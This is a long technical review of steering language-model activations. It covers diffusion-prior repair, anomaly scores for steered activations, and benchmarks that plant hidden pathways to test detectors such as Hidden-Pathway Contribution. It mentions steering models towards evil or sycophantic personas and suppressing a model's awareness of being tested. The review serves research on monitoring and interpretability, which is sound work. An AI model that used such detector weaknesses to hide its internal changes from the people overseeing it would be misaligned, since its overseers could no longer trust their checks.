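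The researchers tested this in three settings. They steered the larger Llama model along 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, steered its chat version towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and used difference-of-means vectors to make text more positive. Another language model graded how strongly each answer expressed the concept and how fluent it was. In all three settings, repaired answers expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. For the evil persona, steering at strength 3 with repair was as fluent as steering at strength 2 without it, though both scored only 34 out of 100. Repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, and priors trained with more compute gave larger gains.

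In one example, the model had to continue a sentence about a government's plans. With steering alone, it wrote a number with a long string of zeros. With stronger steering and repair, it wrote about a new railway line.

But fluent text can still be useless. Neither the repaired model nor the version without repair solved a cubic equation while steered towards proper nouns and dates. The repaired model invented a history of a "supercomputer equation", and the other gave a list of multiple-choice options.

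### Diffusion loss as a score

A network trained to predict velocities for natural activations should be less accurate on unnatural ones. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but they did not test this.

*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) provides a partial test. Hinjos and Urcelay trained a prior on activations from the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, the protein model from the last section. They steered natural activations towards proteins that repel water, rescaling each activation to its original length so that only its direction changed. The average loss rose steadily with steering strength, from 0.87 to 1.74, and one repair pass lowered it to 0.94. The loss therefore responds to changes in direction that a norm score would miss.

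These averages do not show whether the loss can pick out individual failures. Hinjos and Urcelay also generated whole proteins over 30 rounds, steering and replacing a tenth of the amino acids in each round. Increasing the steering strength from zero to its maximum doubled the loss on steered activations but barely changed the predicted structure confidence of the finished proteins. This is only weak evidence against the score, because the replacements alone had already damaged the proteins so much that steering could do little further damage. Even without steering, the replacements lowered average structure confidence from between 0.37 and 0.65, depending on the group of proteins, to between 0.23 and 0.32.

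There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Suppose natural activations follow a standard Gaussian and the network is perfect. At t = 0.5, the mixture contains equal parts of activation and noise, which have the same distribution, so the best prediction of their difference is zero. The expected loss for an activation z₀ is then

1 + ‖z₀‖²/d

A typical activation has ‖z₀‖² close to d and a loss of about 2. The average activation, which is the zero vector, has a loss of 1. The typical activation also has the higher loss at every other noise level strictly between 0 and 1. A detector that flags only high loss would therefore miss the inward collapse described in the last section.

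*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves a related result for reconstruction error, the squared gap between an input and its denoised version. At a given noise level, this error is the diffusion loss multiplied by a constant. The result concerns natural data on two parallel sheets and unusual data halfway between them. In one dimension, suppose the natural values are −1 and 1, and the unusual value is 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser can't distinguish noisy versions of −1 and 1, so it outputs something near 0. The error is then about 1 for the natural values and almost 0 for the unusual one. Under light noise, the denoiser usually recovers −1 or 1, so the natural values have lower error than the unusual one, as expected.

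Their general formula breaks the gap in average error between unusual and natural inputs into two parts. The first measures how much harder the unusual inputs are to denoise, even for a denoiser trained on them. The second measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. If the unusual inputs are easier to denoise, the first part is negative, and when it outweighs the second, they score lower than natural inputs.

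Javid and colleagues reduce the problem by also measuring how strongly the denoiser's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Across 12 pairs of image collections, this combination had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for an established detector based on reconstruction error. The combination could in principle be applied to a prior over activations.

Diffusion loss also requires a lot of computation. The prior for the larger Llama model has 3.4 billion weights, and running it once on a token takes roughly 40% as much computation as running Llama on that token. Because the loss depends on random noise, getting a stable score takes several passes.

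### Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder offers a cheaper score. It converts an activation x into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. An autoencoder that has learned the patterns in natural activations should reconstruct an unnatural one poorly, so ‖x − x̂‖² can serve as a site score.

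It can also need more features than usual, or rarer ones. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signals in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here, s is the median reconstruction error in training, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, while one active on half of them has a weight of zero.

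To test the idea on text that was certainly unfamiliar, they trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos, then trained autoencoders on its activations. Putting a typo in every word raised the number of active features in the sixth layer by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in just 5% of words lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 67% to 51%, and the number of active features rose as typos became more common. These are averages for each typo rate, so they don't show that the questions with the most active features were the ones Llama got wrong.

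The method assumes that the autoencoder is a good stand-in for the language model, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. But autoencoders make errors even on natural activations. The 0.20 increase in prediction loss that Luo and colleagues measured was on ordinary web text. An autoencoder may also have been trained on different text from the language model. The one that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama was trained on chatbot conversations, so it might reconstruct activations from a legal contract poorly even though Llama handles contracts well. An activation with a high reconstruction error may therefore be unusual for the autoencoder but not for the language model.

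A low reconstruction error can also be misleading. If an operator steers along the direction the autoencoder uses to represent one feature, the autoencoder may be able to reconstruct the result by increasing that feature's value, however far the activation has moved. The second part of the energy score could still detect the change if the feature is rare.

Chen and colleagues tested a local version of reconstruction error. They grouped safe prompts by their features, adapted the autoencoder slightly to each group, and scored each new prompt by the reconstruction error of the closest group's autoencoder. In four of six language models, this method's AUROC for detecting unsafe prompts was within 0.005 of a single Gaussian's. It did better in the other two, with 0.92 against 0.84 in GPT-oss 20B and 0.79 against 0.76 in a small Qwen model. They also scored prompts by the distance between feature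 lists. This beat the local reconstruction error in only two of the six models but beat the single Gaussian in five. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise scores the features themselves, in image classifiers.

### When unusual inputs have high likelihood

A generative model can also yield a likelihood, the probability density it assigns to an input. A normalizing flow, for example, converts each input x into a point z in a standard Gaussian through a reversible function. Its log-likelihood is

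log p(x) = log p_Gaussian(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where the second term accounts for how much the function stretches or compresses the space around x. *FlowGuard* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for models trained by flow matching, so a Generative Latent Prior could in principle provide a likelihood as well.

Flagging inputs with low likelihood can fail badly. Researchers trained a flow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers usually had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, so flagging low likelihood gave an AUROC of about 0.06.

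Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a known formula to explain this. If P is the natural distribution, Q the unusual one and M the model, the average log-likelihood of natural inputs minus that of unusual ones is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy H measures how spread out the distribution is. Even a perfect model can assign higher likelihood to the unusual inputs if they are much less spread out than the natural ones.

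For example, suppose natural activations follow the 4,096-dimensional standard Gaussian, and steering halves the length of each one. For a perfect model, the first term is about 1,303 and the second is zero. The shrinking lowers the entropy by about 2,839, so the total is −1,536. The shrunken activations therefore have much higher average likelihood than the natural ones.

Kim and Yoon confirmed the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house-number images. The noise made the images less like anything in CIFAR-10, and the AUROC approached 1 once the noise was strong enough.

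### Typicality tests

A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. *LACToS* (2026) describes how such tests compare an input's negative log-likelihood with the entropy of the natural distribution, which is the average of that quantity over natural inputs. For one activation, the score is

| −log p(x) − H |

Under a standard Gaussian, this equals |‖x‖² − d|/2, so the test becomes the two-sided Mahalanobis test from the last section. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the zero vector is about 45 standard deviations below the mean of ‖x‖². The test therefore flags it, even though it has the highest likelihood of any point.

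The test can still miss unnatural activations because it reduces each one to a single number, its likelihood. If steering moves an activation toward lower density in some directions and higher density in others, the likelihood may end up at its usual value.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, apply a different typicality score to activations. They train a small diffusion model with about eight million weights and compute

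T(z) = ‖∇ log p(z)‖² / κ(z)

The numerator measures how steeply the log-density changes at z, and κ measures how sharply it curves. For a standard Gaussian, T equals ‖z‖²/d, which is 0 at the mean and close to 1 for typical activations. The researchers learn which values of T are common in natural data and flag activations whose values are rare. The table compares this score's AUROC with that of a single Gaussian, using activations averaged over each text's tokens. In one task, the unusual texts were requests of a kind missing from the reference set. In the other, the reference texts were film reviews and the unusual texts came from other sources.

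| Language model | Requests: single Gaussian | Requests: learned score | Reviews: single Gaussian | Reviews: learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The learned score beat the Gaussian only once, and narrowly. The two performed almost equally in the largest model. Averaging over tokens may favour the Gaussian, since averages of many varied values tend to look more Gaussian than the values themselves. A steering detector would usually score single tokens, where the learned model might add more.

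Results on images favour typicality over plain likelihood, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Across the 12 pairs of image collections that Javid and colleagues used, a typicality test had an average AUROC of 0.70 and a diffusion model's likelihood had 0.58, though the two scores came from different kinds of generative model. Results also vary greatly between papers. With CIFAR-10 as the natural collection and house numbers as the unusual one, Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for a reconstruction-based detector, while Barkley and colleagues report 0.39 for the same detector. Such differences suggest that implementation details can matter more than the choice of score.

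The likelihood problem may also be less common outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow's plain likelihood on 47 collections of tabular data, such as medical measurements. Its average AUROC was 0.86, higher than that of any of the 13 competing methods. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. Likelihood also beat six other learned detectors on eight collections of embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes from images or text. However, while its AUROC was 0.76 on news articles, it was only 0.50 on film reviews, no better than chance.

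These results suggest that plain likelihood may work for activations from unusual text. They give less reason to expect it to work for steering, because the protein study in the last section found that steered activations moved towards the mean. A Gaussian model would assign those activations unusually high likelihood.

### Why successful repair is not detection

Luo and colleagues repair every steered activation and measure the average effect on the answers, so the prior doesn't have to identify which activations are bad. The gains are good evidence that strong steering damages fluency partly by producing unnatural activations. But the repair could improve the average answer even if the diffusion loss predicted which answers would fail no better than chance.

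Repairing an activation by moving it towards what is typical can also alter its content, even when it needs no correction. With the steering strength set to zero, Hinjos and Urcelay found that their repair procedure still made proteins more water-repellent, whatever kind of protein they started from. The improvement in typicality also didn't last. When they ran the finished proteins through the model again, the activations were no more typical for proteins made with repair than for those made without it.

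A detector has to predict failure case by case, and comparing steering strengths is not enough to show that it can. Both the diffusion loss and the share of broken answers tend to rise with strength, so the loss could have a high AUROC across all strengths without adding any information beyond the strength, which the operator already knows. A better test would be to steer many requests with the same vector at the same strength, record the loss for each, and check whether the requests with the highest loss get the bad answers.

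A prior of this kind scores each activation without the surrounding text, so even a perfect one would miss the earlier case of a natural activation copied into another prompt. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together, which could reveal such mismatches.

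## Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

Even a perfect model of natural activations could show only that an edit had moved an activation somewhere unusual. Whether the move matters depends on how it changes the computation in later layers. Grant, Han and colleagues make this argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, where they call a departure harmless if it does not affect the later layers, and pernicious if it switches on computation that the model never uses on natural inputs.

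Their main concern is research into how models work. Researchers edit an activation, see the answer they expected, and conclude that the edited part carries the concept they were looking for. That conclusion is wrong if the edit produced the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### Why edits leave the natural distribution

Activation patching, a common edit in this research, copies some or all of an activation from one run into another. Copying only part of it can create combinations that no input produces. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

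They also measured departures in language models with seven to eight billion parameters, using three kinds of edit: adding a difference-of-means vector, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find directions along which copying activations from another run makes the model produce a chosen answer. All three edits left the activations further from a natural sample than a second natural sample was. This shows that departures are common but doesn't show whether they are harmful.

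### Equal distances, different effects

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three numbers and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The second number is zero for every input, so its weight of 2 never has any effect. The table shows two edits to the activation for an input of 1.

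| Vector added | New activation | Distance from nearest natural activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1, −2) | (3, 1, −1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 1) | 3 | 7 |

Adding (2, 1, −2) does not change the output, because the changes to the second and third numbers cancel. Adding (0, 3, 0) sends a large value through a connection that natural inputs never use, called a hidden pathway. The two edited activations have the same norm, distance from every natural activation, and residual from the line on which natural activations lie, so none of these site scores can distinguish them.

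Grant and colleagues define the harmless edits in general terms. If ψ is the computation that follows the edit and X is a set of natural activations, the behavioural null-space is

N = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Adding a vector from this set never changes the result of ψ on those activations.

Their own example shows that difference-of-means steering can trigger a hidden pathway. An activation of four numbers feeds three neurons:

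n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the neurons sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Neuron n₃ is zero on all four. Subtracting the mean for B from the mean for A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

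| B activation | After steering | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer to A in both rows. In the lower row, it does so through n₁, which has the same value on a natural A activation. In the upper row, it works only through n₃, which natural inputs never switch on. Both steered activations are about 0.87 from the nearest natural one. The same vector at the same strength can therefore work normally on one prompt and through a hidden pathway on another, even when the nearest-neighbour score is the same.

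Moving the upper activation to the closest point between the two natural A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three neurons are zero and the answer goes back to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the departure caused the effect. But the same correction moves the lower activation to the same point, so it also cancels an edit that worked through a normal neuron. An effect that disappears after such a correction is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pathway.

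A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which depends on n₃ and on a signal from the context. Without steering, the network never answers C while this signal is below 1, but with n₃ switched on, it answers C once the signal passes 0.75. An operator who tested the steering only in contexts with weaker signals would see the intended answer every time and miss the change.

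### Harm depends on the claim

Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the edit is for. A company that wants its cooking assistant to refuse dangerous requests may not care which neurons produce the refusals, as long as they hold up in other contexts. But a researcher who cites the same refusals as evidence of how the model normally recognises danger would be wrong if they came from a pathway the model doesn't normally use. An evaluator who suppresses a model's awareness of being tested faces a similar problem, because they want to know what the model would do by itself.

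Even a departure in the null-space can undermine some claims. In the three-number network, adding (2, 1, −2) does not change the output, but it changes how much the second and third numbers each contribute, which would mislead someone studying those contributions. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no single list of harmless departures suits every purpose, and they leave open how to identify the harmful ones.

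Liu and Chen built a test around one common claim. They count an intervention as harmful if the model's resulting answer depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same answer. Nobody knows which interventions meet this definition in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen added their own hidden pathways.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Liu and Chen used GPT-2 small (124 million weights), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models did two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the agreement task, they continued phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, they chose "he" or "she" after a phrase about, for example, a king. Liu and Chen tried to switch the answer with interventions that each edited the residual stream at one layer and position.

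A planted unit sits in a later layer and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's MLP (the part that processes each position separately), u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If u·x never exceeds 4 on those prompts and b is 4.2, the unit always outputs zero. An edit that raises u·x to 5.2 makes it output 1. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Half used directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so an edit could trigger them by overshooting in an ordinary direction. The other half used directions in which natural inputs hardly vary.

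The four families of pathway differ in where the units send their output.

| Family | Where the output goes |
|---|---|
| Silent | New neurons that directly change the scores of possible next tokens |
| Hijack | One existing neuron with a large effect on the answer |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each capped so that it stays within its natural range |

Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off. They labeled it a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but the answer flipped back with them off. This label is exact because it relies on removing the pathways rather than on interpreting the model.

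The experiments included 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which differed in model, task, layers, pathway family and random seed. Of the seven types of intervention, two added a difference-of-means vector at strengths of up to 5, one copied a whole activation, and four used directions found by DAS. The published AUROCs pool all seven types, so they do not show how well any detector works on difference-of-means steering alone.

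### Why site scores flag harmless edits

Before turning to language models, Liu and Chen tested the detectors on a small network that sorted inputs into ten classes. They planted hidden pathways in the network and made null-space edits, which could not affect its answer. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the interventions that depended on a pathway, then counted how many of the harmless edits it flagged.

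| Detector | False positive rate on harmless edits | AUROC among successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 95% | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis | nearly 100% | 0.75 |
| Local PCA residual | 93% | 0.62 |
| Add the departure to natural activations | 4% | 0.87 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0% | 0.94 |

The site scores failed for the same reason as in the three-number network. The harmless edits moved activations far from natural ones, and the scores did not account for which directions the later layers use. These false positive rates apply to harmless edits. The rate on unedited text could be much lower, since natural activations score low by design.

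Grant and colleagues proposed the detector in the fourth row. It isolates the part of the edited activation that lies off a flat patch fitted to nearby natural activations, adds that part to other natural activations, and measures how much the output changes. This measurement uses the later layers, which explains the detector's low false positive rate here. The detector was much less reliable in the language models, where its AUROC for wrong-mechanism successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

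### When wrong-mechanism successes look more natural

The next table gives AUROCs for the language models, computed only on interventions that produced the intended answer. The ranges cover the silent, hijack and distributed families.

| Model and task | Nearest neighbour | Local PCA | Mahalanobis | Hidden-Pathway Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.83–0.87 |
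| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.89–0.94 |
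| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.22–0.26 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.96 |

In most rows, the nearest-neighbour and local PCA scores had AUROCs below 0.5, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to score as more natural than genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance did fairly well on GPT-2 but was below chance on Qwen.

Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while changing it through the normal mechanism often takes a larger edit. Suppose an edit of length 1 is enough with a pathway, but the normal mechanism needs an edit of length 3. Every success at length 1 then depends on a pathway, and genuine successes need longer edits.

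Reversing the score would not fix this, because many small edits also fail, and those are even closer to natural activations. When Liu and Chen scored all interventions, including the failures, both distances were above chance in every row, at 0.53 to 0.84, so a reversed score would do worse than guessing on that task. The label there was slightly different, namely whether the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer. A site score may help find interventions that engage a pathway at all, but it may mislead someone who has already seen the right answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

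### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is the downstream test that Liu and Chen propose. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts, group the runs by answer, and record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of each later neuron's values.
2. Repeat the edited run, forcing every later neuron to stay within the range for the answer that the edited model gave. Each layer receives the already clamped values from the layers before it.
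3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

The preference is the logit difference, LD, between the two possible answers. If LD_c is the difference after clamping, the score is

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_c)) / m

where m is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. Suppose an edited model prefers "she" by 4, clamping reduces this to 1, and the natural median is 2. HPC is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so activity outside the natural range supplied one and a half times a typical preference.

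In the four-number network, clamping would hold n₃ at zero. This would remove all support for the answer that depended on n₃ without affecting support for the one that depended on n₁. An edit in the null-space doesn't change the later neurons, so its HPC is zero. The 0% false positive rate in the small network therefore follows from how the test works.

The comparison in language models also favours HPC to some extent. A silent pathway's neurons have a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping switches them off, which is nearly the same operation that produced the labels. Liu and Chen therefore treat the silent, hijack and distributed families as sanity checks. Clamping still improved on a score that only measures how far later activations lie from their typical region. Among successful interventions, that score's AUROC was 0.57 to 0.94 on these three families, compared with 0.82 to 1.00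 for HPC. Later activity can be unusual without influencing the answer, and clamping tests for that influence.

The test's results also depend on which neurons it clamps. A stricter version clamped only neurons that are almost never active in natural runs. It did poorly on the hijack and distributed families, scoring 0.51 to 0.77, because those pathways use neurons that are often active in natural runs.

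The AUROCs are not reliable to two decimal places. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. AUROCs also vary somewhat between configurations, which the averages don't show. Converting scores to ranks within each configuration and then pooling all the GPT-2 gender interventions gave HPC an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.77 on the three families, though it still beat the local PCA residual by a wide margin.

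### Normal neurons in an abnormal combination

Clamping only changes neurons that leave their natural range, so it doesn't affect edits in the in-range family, which keep each of the 128 neurons within its range and make only the combination unnatural. For example, suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 on natural text, but one is always low when the other is high. If an edit sets both to 0.9, both values are still within range, so clamping changes neither.

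To detect such combinations, Liu and Chen tried a version of HPC that, before clamping, projects each later layer's neuron values onto a flat patch fitted to the 30 nearest natural examples. The table lists AUROCs among successful interventions.

| Model and task | Local PCA at the edit | HPC, clamping only | HPC, projecting then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
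| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helped in all six rows for the larger models, but on Qwen's gender task it raised the AUROC only to about chance, and no other detector was reliably better. That row includes six of 24 configurations, because the others produced too few wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen describe the in-range case as unsolved.

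It may also be the most relevant case for steering. A steering vector affects many later neurons at once, and each could shift modestly. The benchmark does not show how often this produces a harmful combination in practice, but a detector that checks neurons one at a time would miss it.

### What unmodified models showed

Liu and Chen then looked for hidden pathways in the same four models without planting any, so they had no true labels. Instead, they counted the successful interventions with an HPC above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical natural preference. They also added a third task, in which the model must identify which of two named people receives something.

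Difference-of-means steering almost never reached this level. The share rounded to 0.0% in nine of the eleven combinations of model and task, and on the gender task it was 0.1% in Pythia-1.4B and 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. For copying whole activations and ordinary DAS, it was never above 0.8%. HPC was at most weakly correlated with the local PCA distance at the edit, but there were so few high HPC values that the distance had little to predict.

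The researchers ran a positive control to find out what this check could have missed, applying the same cutoff to the models with planted pathways, where they knew the right answers. It caught between 80% and 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the silent, hijack and distributed families. For in-range pathways it caught at most 2.6%, and in several cases none. The low figures are therefore good evidence that steering on these tasks rarely depends on individual neurons leaving their normal range, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of neuron activations.

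The check also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it does not cover effects at other positions. It needs a fixed set of possible answers, because the ranges come from natural runs with the same answer. Steering a chatbot towards refusal or honesty produces whole paragraphs, and it isn't clear which natural runs to compare them with. The largest models tested had about seven billion parameters, and the tasks had one-word answers, which may need much weaker steering than changing a model's personality.

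The check found one group of suspicious cases. Liu and Chen ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the main directions of natural variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, with only one of those main directions excluded, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task had an HPC above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 comparable successes did. The Qwen cases may be natural hidden pathways, but clamping can also exaggerate an effect if still later layers react to it. They came from a search designed to avoid the normal mechanism, so they are not evidence about ordinary steering.

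### How common are natural hidden pathways?

Because the benchmark's pathways are planted, how often interventions used them does not show how often natural ones exist, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. The benchmark can still show that a detector fails. If a score misses a planted pathway, an operator has little reason to trust it to find an unknown one.

But the objection also weakens one of the negative results. The site scores fell below chance partly because Liu and Chen made their pathways easy to trigger. They set the strength so that exceeding the natural maximum by one standard deviation shifted the logit difference by about 3. Natural pathways might need much larger departures, and site scores would then do better. The suspicious cases in Qwen are some evidence for this, since their local PCA distances were 2.5 to 7 times those of whole-activation copies at the same place. Grant and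 colleagues also found distance useful in a small artificial task, where they compared 30 DAS-style alignments. Those that moved activations further from natural ones tended to work less well on classes they had not been trained on.

Researchers had already argued about how common such pathways are. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction inside one MLP that seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence. When they copied the activation's component along that direction from a sentence with the names swapped, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 47%. Copying the MLP's full activation, which should have included whatever the direction carried, slightly increased the preference. Much of the direction had no effect on the MLP's output because the output weights map it to zero, and removing that part reduced the drop from 47% to 13.5%.

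They expect similar directions in many MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model, and they found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They consider the residual stream safer. A direction they found there kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. This is somewhat reassuring for steering, which usually edits the residual stream, but their experiments copied natural values rather than pushing activations beyond them.

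In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry is common but deny that it is a fault. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because copying along the direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases.

They add a counterexample based on the three-number network, but it fails because it copies along a vector without first rescaling it to length one. The direction (0, 0, 1) carries the input to the output, and removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shortened vector has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject a sound direction. Makelov and colleagues instead copy along the line that the vector defines, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length one and restores the full effect. The rescaled test is still no use in this network,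 because it would also accept an equal mix of the first and second numbers, the direction that Makelov and colleagues built the network to expose.

The most recent evidence comes from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), which studied fourteen unmodified models with up to 32 billion weights. It compared copying one learned direction with copying the whole activation, which transfers everything the model computed at that point. In a small Qwen model classifying film reviews, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. In six small models, some learned directions also had clear effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

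Most of the excess inside the network passed through attention, which HPC does not clamp, so Liu and Chen's check could have missed effects of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the excess mainly to the training objective, which rewards ever larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

Their theory is more favourable to difference-of-means vectors, which are computed by averaging rather than by searching for the largest effect. If every pair of inputs changes the activation along a single line, copying along the difference of means has about the same effect as copying the whole activation. The approximation holds for small changes and for positions taken from natural runs. Adding the vector at strength 5 falls well outside both conditions.

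## How later layers respond to a steered activation

Clamping later neurons tests whether an answer depends on activity outside its normal range. A more general question is what happens to a steered activation as it passes through the remaining layers. Let δ be the difference between the steered and unsteered activations at the same layer and position. At the edited layer, δ is the steering strength times the steering vector. If f is the update that the next layer adds, the difference after that layer is

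δ_next = δ + f(h + δ) − f(h)

If the layer computes the same update with and without the edit, the last two terms cancel and the layer passes the change on intact. If the update shifts by −0.5δ, the layer halves the change. The update may also shift in a new direction, such as one that leads to a refusal, which moves the activation into a region associated with different behaviour.

### Damping and passing on

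Neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's updates even in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's update tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

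To check that the second layer was reacting to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's update in Llama 3.1 8B to between zero and twice its normal size. The second layer opposed larger updates more strongly. This opposition began to weaken once the update was more than doubled, and the researchers suggest that steering may need large strengths to overcome it.

The correction is also selective. The next layer roughly cancelled many of the fifty directions that contributed most to the first layer's update, and strengthened others by about half. Together, the fifty directions accounted for at least 15% of the update's variance. These experiments rescaled the model's own updates, so they don't show how much of a typical steering vector the next layer would remove.

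In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far this moved the activation at the second-to-last layer from its unedited value. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the distance grew quickly.

That angle depended on the direction. In Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as gender and wealth had larger effects than random directions at the same angle. The most sensitive directions changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive. This fits Bodin and colleagues' finding that a random vector broke no answers at a strength where a refusal vector of the same length broke most of them.

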